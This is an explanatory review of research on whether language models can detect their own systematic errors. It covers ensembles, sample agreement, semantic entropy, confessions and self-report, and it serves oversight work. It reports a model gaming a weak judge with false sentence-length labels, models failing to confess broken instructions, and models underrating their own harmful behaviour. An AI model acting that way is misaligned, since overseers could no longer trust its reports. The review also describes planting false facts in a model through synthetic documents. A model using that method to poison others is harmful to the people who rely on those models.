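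A model can sometimes help expose errors it has no specific reason to suspect. Suppose its training data include articles reporting that handbooks misplace the decimal point in a quarter of the doses for one family of drugs, without listing which doses. The model could lower its confidence from 97% to 75% on all 400 questions about the family. An overseer who checks every answer below 80% confidence would then check all 400 and find about 100 errors, including the 50 mg dose, even though the model gave that dose the same confidence as the others.

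Such doubt applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it also lowers confidence in the right ones. In an example from the encyclopedia, Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and Anton is correct. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. If they adopt that figure, each becomes 60% confident in their own conclusion. Some philosophers hold that Ana should instead be 60% confident in Anton's conclusion, but she has learned nothing that shows she is the one who made the mistake.

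The same is true of the 400 answers at 75%. Within the family, the AUROC is .5, and the overseer has to check four answers for every error. If the articles had instead suggested that misprints could occur anywhere, applying the same caution to every drug would mean checking all 10,000 of the hospital's answers.

The kind of evidence matters too. The doctor's lack of sleep casts doubt on her reasoning, but a rested colleague who reached the same diagnosis from the same tests would have no cause for concern. A misprint misleads even someone who reasons perfectly, so it is closer to another of the encyclopedia's examples, in which someone sees a cloth that looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. Everyone who relied on the cloth's appearance then has reason to doubt its color. To doubt the dose, a model needs evidence about the handbooks, not evidence that it is bad at arithmetic.

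A model also can't get this evidence by checking its own answers. The encyclopedia describes a doctor with a reputation for unreliability who reviews past decisions, counts each one as correct if it still seems right, and arrives at an excellent record. A model that checked its remembered doses against its own memory would get a similarly inflated score. Whether current models can identify the errors they learned in training any better than this is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

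### Contradictions in a model's answers

Language models are not coherent, so overseers can sometimes find errors by comparing a model's answers. A coherent reasoner's probabilities for "the dose is 5 mg" and "the dose is 50 mg" cannot add up to more than 100%. A model might give 97% to 50 mg when a nurse asks for the dose, and 60% to 5 mg when a pharmacist asks how much is in the one tablet that patients take each day. These add up to 157%, so at least one is too high.

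The self-calibration identity can fail in the same way. A model might state 97% confidence in each of 100 doses, then answer "about 80" when asked how many of the 100 are right. A coherent reasoner would have to answer 97. The incoherent model's lower figure reveals a doubt that its individual answers didn't show, and it might be the better estimate, for example because the second question leads the model to draw on what it has read about errors in handbooks.

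So the results about coherent reasoners do not show that a language model must be unable to recognize its own systematic errors. The identity, Dawid's theorem and Egan and Elga's bound all assume coherence, so they do not apply to a model that contradicts itself.

The two-worlds argument does not assume that the model's answers are consistent. If the data are the same in both worlds, the model contradicts itself in the same places in both, so its contradictions can't show which world it is in. The contradiction about the tablet was useful because texts about 5 mg tablets are more likely in world A. If every text repeats the misprint and no other data are relevant to the dose, the model will also give 350 mg as the weekly total, and its answers will agree.

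### What the two-worlds argument establishes

Let w be the probability that the dose is 50 mg, given all the training data and the model's inputs. As shown earlier, a model minimises its expected Brier penalty by stating w, which still leaves an expected penalty of w(1 − w). If the data and inputs stay the same, no change to the training procedure, the wording of the question or the way of reading confidence can reduce the penalty further.

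Suppose w is .97 for each of 400 drugs, and nothing in the data distinguishes one drug from another. A model that states 97% confidence for every drug is well calibrated, and about 12 of its answers will be wrong. An overseer can't use the model's confidence to find them, so choosing 40 answers to check by confidence would turn up 1.2 errors on average, the same as choosing 40 at random.

The overseer can improve on this only with evidence that differs between the two worlds, such as a pharmacist's knowledge, a laboratory measurement or a handbook that was not copied from the misprinted one. Some of this evidence may already be in the training data, as with the texts about 5 mg tablets. A model that reasons better could then use it to lower its confidence where it is wrong.

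## Why a model's disagreement with itself does not measure bias

Many methods estimate a model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary. An overseer can ask one model the same question many times, or train several copies and compare their answers. A Bayesian statistician can calculate a posterior, which is a probability distribution over possible models, and see how far those models' predictions differ. All these methods measure spread, so if every answer to a dosing question is 50 mg, the result is zero whether the right dose is 50 mg or 5 mg.

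### Noise, bias and variance

Statisticians divide a predictor's expected error into three parts. Let y be the quantity to predict and f its true average for a given input. Let f̂ be the prediction of a model whose training involved some chance, such as random starting weights, and f̄ the average prediction over all such training runs. Then

E[(y − f̂)²] = E[(y − f)²] + (f − f̄)² + E[(f̂ − f̄)²].

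The first term is noise, the variation in outcomes that nobody could predict from the input. The second is the squared bias, where bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. The third is variance, which measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average.

Suppose five copies of a model estimate a drug's dose at 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 mg. Their average is 50 and their variance is 2. If the right dose is 50 mg, the bias is zero and the average squared error is 2. If the right dose is 5 mg, the squared bias is 45² = 2,025 and the average squared error is 2,027. The variance is 2 in both cases because it depends only on the estimates. In the second case, averaging the five estimates would only reduce the squared error from 2,027 to 2,025.

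### What an ensemble misses

In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025, revised 2026), Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue that popular methods leave bias out of their estimates of a model's ignorance and count some of that bias as noise. Their main example is an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the outcome. The usual method estimates noise as the average of the predicted variances, and ignorance, which more data could reduce, as the variance of the predicted means.

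They generated data from the curve

y = sin(1 / (5(x + .16)³)) + noise, where the noise has variance x⁴.

The curve is hard to learn but has almost no noise for small x, and is easy to learn but noisy for large x. A good method should therefore give a high estimate of ignorance for small x and a high estimate of noise for large x. However, the networks were trained with regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, and the ensemble missed the true curve for small x. Because its members missed the curve in similar ways, the estimate of ignorance stayed low there. The estimate of noise rose instead, even though there was hardly any noise.

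This happens because each network learns its variance from the squared distances between its predicted mean and the data. The variance that fits best is

(true noise variance) + (f − f̂)²,

which includes the network's own error. At x = .1, for example, the true noise variance is .0001. If a network misses the curve there by .5, the best-fitting variance is .2501.

An overseer who used total uncertainty to choose which predictions to check would still have chosen the right ones. Someone who trusted the breakdown of that total would have wrongly concluded that more data could not help. In the case of the misprinted dose, even the total stays low. The noise estimate rose in the example because the training data contradicted the predictions, but the misprinted texts all give the dose as 50 mg.

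Ensembles also miss part of the variance because their members share one dataset. Their disagreement reflects randomness in training but not in which data researchers collected. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble's estimate of ignorance was lower than the variance they measured. Other methods also underestimated it, including ensembles trained on random resamples of one dataset. These findings are consistent with the good results of ensembles on distorted images, since networks often disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

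Bayesian methods have the same limitation. The spread of their predictions depends on a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data, and a prior can push all the plausible models in the same wrong direction. The data can do the same, for example when a method treats a hundred copies of one misprint as independent sources.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of ignorance as lower bounds and assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

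### When spread adds nothing to the average

Some researchers hope that the spread among an ensemble's members can at least show which of two equally confident predictions to trust. Suppose the members give probabilities of .6, .7 and .8 for one event and .4, .7 and 1.0 for another. The mean is .7 both times, but the second set looks less reliable.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, calls a predictor epistemically calibrated if, among all cases with a given set of probabilities, the event's frequency equals the mean of that set. For such a predictor, the event would happen 70% of the time with either set above. Hoarau proves that the spread then carries no information about the outcome beyond the mean, because the frequency is 70% for every set with a mean of .7, and learning which set the ensemble produced does not change it. If events with widely spread probabilities and a mean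 of .7 happened only 60% of the time, the spread would help to predict them, but the predictor would not be epistemically calibrated.

Hoarau takes a more favourable view of these methods than Jiménez and colleagues and describes the two positions as complementary. On this view, nobody can estimate a model's ignorance completely, because of bias, but users can still trust individual predictions from an epistemically calibrated model. They can also test for the property. Let r be the frequency of the event among cases with a given set of probabilities φ. Then

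average of (r − φ)² = variance of φ + (r − mean of φ)².

The last term is zero exactly when the predictor is epistemically calibrated. The spread then correctly measures how far the individual members are from r. In tests on small photographs, random forests, which combine many decision trees, did worst by this standard. Two methods that create variety by randomly switching off parts of a network did well.

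Like ordinary calibration, the test requires labelled outcomes and can hide poor accuracy within a group. If the hospital used an ensemble whose members all assigned 90% confidence to each of its 10,000 answers, the ensemble would be perfectly epistemically calibrated, even though only 18% of its answers about the misprinted drugs would be correct.

### Repeated answers from one language model

Training many copies of a large language model is expensive, so researchers usually draw repeated answers from a single one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the decomposition to these answers, where the randomness comes mainly from sampling instead of training. This changes what counts as bias. An error that one training run produces but most others would not is part of the variance across runs, but it is bias for the model from that run because it recurs in every sample.

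For answers that are simply right or wrong, let p be the share of samples that are right. The error rate then splits into

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p),

where the first term is squared bias and the second is variance.

| Share of samples that are right | Error rate | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| .97 | .03 | .0009 | .0291 |
| .50 | .50 | .2500 | .2500 |
| .03 | .97 | .9409 | .0291 |

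A model that nearly always gives the right answer can have the same variance and sample agreement as one that nearly always gives the same wrong answer.

The share of error that comes from variance depends on the task. Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier. Resampling can therefore expose much of the error on long, hard tasks, but less of the error that remains on easy questions, where an overseer may see little reason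 to check.

### Semantic entropy and the errors it leaves out

Two answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning, which makes agreement hard to count. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sampling ten answers and putting two in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy is then

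−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the groups. If eight answers mean 5 mg and two mean 50 mg, and each group's probability is its share of the answers, the entropy is .50. If all ten mean the same, it is 0.

In tests on open models from 2023, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of .790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with .691 for entropy that ignores meaning and .698 for a version of P(True).

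Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors a model makes consistently because it learned from erroneous data, and say their method does not help with systematically bad output.

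In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects consistent errors. They counted an error as consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Their test sets mixed correct answers with either consistent or inconsistent errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of .82 to .92 for inconsistent errors but only .36 to .54 for consistent ones.

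Part of this drop follows from the design, since a measure of agreement cannot detect errors that were chosen for perfect agreement. The decline in other measures is more informative. P(True) fell from .67–.85 to .53–.75. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better, at .75–.86 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. Some consistent errors therefore leave signs in the model's internal states, unlike the pure case of the misprint.

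Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

### An audit of 265,000 answers

Ding audited sample agreement on a larger scale. In a graduate course, 53 participants each drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Several participants often received the same question, so Ding could check whether an error recurred with different prompts.

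Agreement and correctness were positively but weakly related. Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from .20 to .59. The table shows four of the results on GPQA.

| Model | Mean agreement | Majority answer right | Results with agreement of at least 80% | Share of these that are wrong | Rank correlation |
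|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | .76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | .21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | .82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | .35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | .79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | .38 |
| GPT-4.1 | .89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | .20 |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other most, but its answers were slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini's. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Its error rate on other results, inferred from the table, was about 65%, so answers with high agreement were modestly more accurate. For GPT-4.1 mini, the corresponding error rates were 36% and about 68%.

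Many of these errors were systematic. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. In a separate test, Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across orders on only 56% of the questions. The answer key may also have been wrong for a few questions, which would make the models look less accurate than they were.

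The 48% is not a reliable estimate for current systems, because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far less capable than they are. The participants also wrote their own prompts and did not log the exact model version. When Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known version, GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than GPT-4.1 mini at equal accuracy, but the sample was too small to confirm the weaker correlation.

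Newer models from another company, Anthropic, showed a similar pattern. With ten samples per question on 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but more accurate, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Two of the three Claude models also shared wrong answers with GPT-4.1 more often than chance would explain, so using one model to check another may miss errors they share.

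### Reasoning and voting

Ding's main audit did not cover models trained to reason at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Reasoning raised that rate in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points, and the effect remained on questions where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning.

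This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. They varied the length of reasoning and looked at all answers, whereas Althoubi turned reasoning on or off and compared only the wrong ones.

Agreement between samples still separated right answers from wrong ones well in Althoubi's tests, with an AUROC between .81 and .94 when reasoning was on. Most of the questions were mathematics problems with open answers, where two samples rarely give the same wrong number by chance. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit how well any such score can work, because they look the same as answers the model knew.

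Overseers often take a majority vote over the samples, which reduces variance but strengthens bias. Suppose each sample is right with probability .4 and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. A majority of five samples is right about 32% of the time, and a majority of 65 only about 5%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly because the gains on other questions were larger. Both models are small and performed poorly on these questions.

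Voting can also lower a model's average score. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that voting cut GPT-OSS 20B's score on one measure of how well it checks mathematical solutions from 76% to 32%.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model can also be consistently wrong on one prompt about something it gets right on another. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer in all six attempts. They added harmless text to the prompt, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and measured the model's certainty whenever its answer became wrong.

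*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, used more kinds of prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate. In tests on three base models, changes to the prompt produced errors on 3% to 14% of the questions that a model could otherwise answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions, and whether certainty was measured by token probability, the probability gap between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy.

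The 9% to 43% is therefore a share of the errors on known questions, not of all answers or all errors. If a model gets 10% of known questions wrong and 30% of those errors have high certainty, it makes high-certainty errors on 3% of known questions.

These high-certainty errors are partly systematic. On one set of questions, those from two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for randomly chosen errors. Methods that withhold uncertain answers caught many other errors but did poorly on these.

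Both studies leave out questions that the model never answers correctly, so they do not cover the misprinted dose. For the errors they do cover, rewording the question may lead the model to answer correctly, which would expose the kind of contradiction described earlier.

### Where sample agreement helps

Disagreement is still good evidence of error. If a question has one right answer and the most common answer makes up a share A of the samples, at most a share A can be right, so the error rate is at least 1 − A. For example, if 60% of the samples give the most common answer, an overseer can conclude without an answer key that at least 40% are wrong. When all the samples agree, the lower bound is zero, which doesn't rule out any error rate.

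Agreement can also save computation. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers show a consensus. The rule needed about 20 samples per question instead of 50, and the majority answer had the same error rate. The rule works because further samples would rarely change the majority answer, whether or not it is right.

Using agreement to choose between models was less successful. Ding simulated a system that started with cheaper models and passed a question to a more expensive one when agreement was low, ending with GPT-4.1. At best, the system answered 36% of the GPQA questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 40%. The system sent the hardest questions to a model that was more consistent but no more accurate.

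## What models report about errors their training gave them

Most studies of confidence collect a model's wrong answers without knowing where they came from. Experimenters can avoid this problem by training a model on a false statement they have chosen and then asking the model about it, so they know which answers are wrong and why. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had already completed its ordinary training.

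### Planting a false fact

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true, including supporting background and likely consequences. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers then trained Llama to predict the text of these documents. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, partly to keep Llama from bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

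A model trained this way learns the error by predicting text, as it would learn a misprinted dose. Unlike in the misprint case, Llama had usually learned the truth beforehand. The false facts fell into four classes.

| Class | Example | What contradicted it in the earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing |
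| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The first class is most like the misprinted dose, because no earlier text contradicts these facts. It is also the weakest demonstration of what training can do, since the model often favoured the false version before the experiment.

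One false fact in the training documents was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model had learned it, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents consistently used all but the egregious false facts in practical tasks, including estimates that depended on those facts only through several steps of reasoning. A single planted error can produce wrong answers to many questions that never mention it.

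Two methods that required fewer resources did worse. Editing particular weights often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the others. Asserting the fact in the model's instructions worked in practical tasks, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers challenged the model.

### Asking the model to look for the error

The most direct challenge was a prompt that stated that the model had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. An overseer would not normally know that such an error exists. Models trained on the documents gave the false answer only slightly less often than before. Models given the false fact in their instructions gave it much less often, which shows that the challenge could bring out the truth in a model that still had access to it.

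In another test, the model read a passage containing the false fact it was trained on and had to identify the error. It usually failed, except on the least plausible facts. Slocum and colleagues also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, argue against the false fact over four turns and point out contradictions. The trained models mostly kept their position, and often tried to persuade the other model with details from the invented documents.

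Models abandoned the egregiously false facts more easily, and sometimes contradicted themselves in ways an overseer can use. One model applied the inverse cube law when solving physics problems, but identified the same law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and tried four ways of making it reason longer, with instructions to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. None consistently reduced the false answers. One transcript includes the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but the model's final answer is still 450°F. The reasoning never exceeded about 1,200 tokens, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. A stronger reasoning model might do better, though in their tests planted facts persisted at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones.

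None of these tests measured confidence on a scale. A judge model classified each answer as closer to the truth or to the false fact, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. A model with 60% confidence in the false fact could have scored the same as one with 99% confidence. The tests show that asking a model to doubt itself rarely changes its answer, but not whether it lowers the model's confidence.

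### Traces inside the model

An overseer with access to the model's internals can try a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained one on general knowledge. For most classes of planted fact, the probe classified the false version as true and the original as false.

They then made the probe's task easier. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts that they had not planted, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics before testing it on the remaining one. These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all the events after the end of the training data and three of the five events before it.

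Even when the probe succeeded, it may not have detected doubt. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up on this difference. A misprint copied from one handbook to the next would not come with such words.

The results fit the two-worlds argument. When earlier training contradicted a false fact, some trace of the conflict often survived inside the model, even if its answers did not reveal it. But the probe could not distinguish an uncontradicted false fact from a true one.

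### Confessions

Honesty training can help with errors that a model has detected and concealed, but not with errors it has not detected. OpenAI's work on confessions comes close to separating these two kinds of error.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a confession, a second output that a model produces after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task therefore keeps any reward it got for the answer and gets additional reward for admitting that it cheated.

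In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to be the better strategy even if the judge is easy to fool. If a false confession gets past the judge half the time, the model still does better by telling the truth as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. That is usually easy to achieve, because a model that has cheated can point to where it did so.

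OpenAI tested whether a model would admit to errors that its training had rewarded. It trained the model with a judge that was bad at counting. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge often accepted the labels. As training continued, the judge caught fewer violations. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, which were its reports on whether it had followed the instructions. The confessions still became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly 100% of its violations.

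OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all runs, so we can't tell from it what share of violations went unreported. If the model broke its instructions in 60% of runs, it concealed or overlooked 7% of the violations, but if it did so in only 20% of runs, it concealed or overlooked 22%.

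For systematic error, the cause of the misses matters more than their number. OpenAI reports that almost all of them happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. The separate reward removes the incentive to hide a known fault, but it gives the model no information about faults it has not detected.

It is less clear how much dishonesty there was to remove. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often said it had failed an objective, rather than that it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. This could reflect more careful checking as much as greater honesty. On a test of deliberate underperformance, confessions appeared to get worse, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without explicitly saying why.

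A model that had learned the misprinted dose would honestly report that it had given the correct one. The judge would not correct this report, because it works without ground truth. Not needing ground truth also lets developers use confessions on any training task. Barak and colleagues also warn of "unknown-unknowns", where a model may answer the confession request honestly but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

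Confessions are better suited to statements that a model has reason to think are false. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knows are false when instructed to do so and when it judges the harm to be low. In these cases the model has the right answer, and rewarding honesty can lead it to report that answer.

### Confident errors in judging bias

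Planted facts show what can happen, but not how confident models are in the errors left by their normal training. Arronte Alvarez and Fincham (2026), in *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents*, tested this for judgments about stereotypes. They had a language model rewrite conversations between students of English and an AI tutor so that each included one stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral statement. Two experts checked the results and discarded 117, which left 1,727. Three models then classified each conversation and stated their confidence.

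| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 89.4% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 93.4% | 91.2% |

The models did better than always guessing one class, which would have been right about a third of the time, but their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Asking for a separate confidence in each of the three classes lowered their confidence in wrong answers by 7 to 8 points, but also lowered it in right answers. When Arronte Alvarez and Fincham asked the models to reconsider, the models changed 0.1% of their judgments.

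Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most cautious of the three models by the study's measure, but it reported at least 90% confidence for 34% of its errors, 80% to 89% for another 38%, and 70% to 79% for 24%. An overseer who checked every answer with a confidence below 80% would have caught 28% of the errors, and one who checked only those below 70% would have caught 4%.

Claude also tended to err by calling conversations neutral. It recognised 90% of the neutral conversations but only 18% of the anti-stereotypical ones, and about half of the conversations it called neutral were not. On anti-stereotypical conversations, its average confidence was 73% when it was right and 83% when it was wrong, so an overseer who checked the least confident answers first would have tended to reach the correct ones before the errors.

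This pattern looks like systematic error, although the study did not trace it to anything in the training data. Some of it may also come from the labels, because a remark that contradicts a stereotype can easily pass for an ordinary one, and a reader who called it neutral would not obviously be biased.

### Coding agents that expect to succeed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks, in which a model has to repair or extend a real software project. They gave three models the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. A second agent, built on the same model, then examined each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct. The second agent could read the code but not run the tests.

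In a variant, the reviewing agent had to search for bugs before giving its estimate. The table's last two columns compare how well the estimates ranked successes above failures under each instruction.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean prediction, ordinary review | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | .58 | .55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | .51 | .57 |
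| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | .55 | .64 |

All three models now have successors, so the success rates are out of date. But the overconfidence was consistent. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions about failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success.

Searching for bugs sometimes exposed an error that the ordinary review had missed. One change that failed had added a field to the list of data that a library catalogue retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it a 25% chance, after reading further and finding that another function would drop the field before it reached the user.

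The reviewer could do this because, unlike with the misprinted dose, the evidence of the error was there to be read.

Searching for bugs lowered Gemini's confidence by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 points on successful ones. Claude's confidence fell by 16 and 8 points, respectively. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on failed and successful tasks, which improves calibration but doesn't help identify the failures. Ordinary recalibration gave that model a lower calibration error than the bug search did, .01 compared with .30.

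Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates while the work was in progress. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), so an overseer who took the decline for growing awareness of problems would probably be mistaken.

### Tendencies that models can describe

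The best evidence for self-report comes from training that changes a model's behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky decisions. When asked afterwards how they choose between lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another of their experiments, in which a model trained on insecure code could report that it writes insecure code.

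These reports can be precise. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for their features. The model could state the weights accurately without seeing its own choices, and further training made its statements more accurate.

The insecure code is a systematic error in the sense used here, and the model reported it without being prompted with examples. This is probably because its earlier training had covered computer security extensively, so it could compare the code it had learned to write with what that training had taught it about good code.

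Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, used training data closer to the misprint. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then trained the same models on the correct answers. Earlier research had found that training on wrong answers can make a model behave badly in unrelated ways, such as giving dangerous advice. At each stage, the researchers measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to rate themselves, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

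| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | .07 | .04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | .71 | .62 |
| After correct trivia answers | .43 | .14 |

Across 15 models, including some trained on insecure code, the rank correlation between the models' harmfulness and their self-ratings was .79. An overseer who asked the models about themselves after the first round of training would have had a clear warning.

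After the second round, the same overseer would have been too optimistic, because the self-ratings fell by more than three quarters while measured harmfulness fell by about 40%. The gap arose mainly in the two smaller models. The levels of the two measures are not strictly comparable, because Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, but they did so at every stage.

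The self-ratings also concerned character, such as whether the model was good or evil, honest or dishonest. Nobody asked the models whether their trivia answers were right. A low honesty rating gives an overseer reason to distrust the model in general, but doesn't show which answers to check. The low self-ratings may also be another symptom of the bad behaviour rather than an observation about it. Vaugrante and colleagues themselves interpret the high correlations as signs of a single underlying state.

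In other tests, models have described themselves poorly. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients in dishes raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the constraints when asked fell from .48 to .16 out of 5. It did better when judging ingredients individually, so it still had some access to the knowledge.

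Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied behaviour that nobody had specially trained into the models. They asked twelve models and variants, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to predict how often they would misbehave or make mistakes in various situations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of several school subjects. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was .04. It rose to .24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour just as well. The frontier models' predictions were no better than those of the smaller models.

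The errors also tended to favour the models. Models predicted a rate of harmful behaviour 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure.

These findings are compatible with those of Betley and colleagues, who trained one strong tendency into a model and asked it to name the tendency. Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a tendency would be stronger or weaker. A model could correctly describe itself as risk-seeking without being able to predict which lotteries it would choose. An overseer deciding which answers to check needs to know how the model's behavior varies between situations.

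### Trivia errors that confidence did catch

Meyer and colleagues report the most favourable result for individual answers. On their 99 trivia questions, the confidence stated along with each answer had an AUROC of .956 for DeepSeek Flash and .937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement with three further samples did much worse, at .765 and .790 respectively.

DeepSeek made nine of these errors, and in four cases all three further samples repeated the wrong answer. An overseer who relied on agreement would have trusted those four answers, but the model's stated confidence in them was comparatively low. Its 90 right answers and nine wrong ones form 810 pairs, and an AUROC of .956 means that confidence ranked the wrong answer higher in the equivalent of only about 36 of them, counting a tie as half. Even if the four repeated errors accounted for all 36, each would on average have ranked above only nine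 of the 90 right answers.

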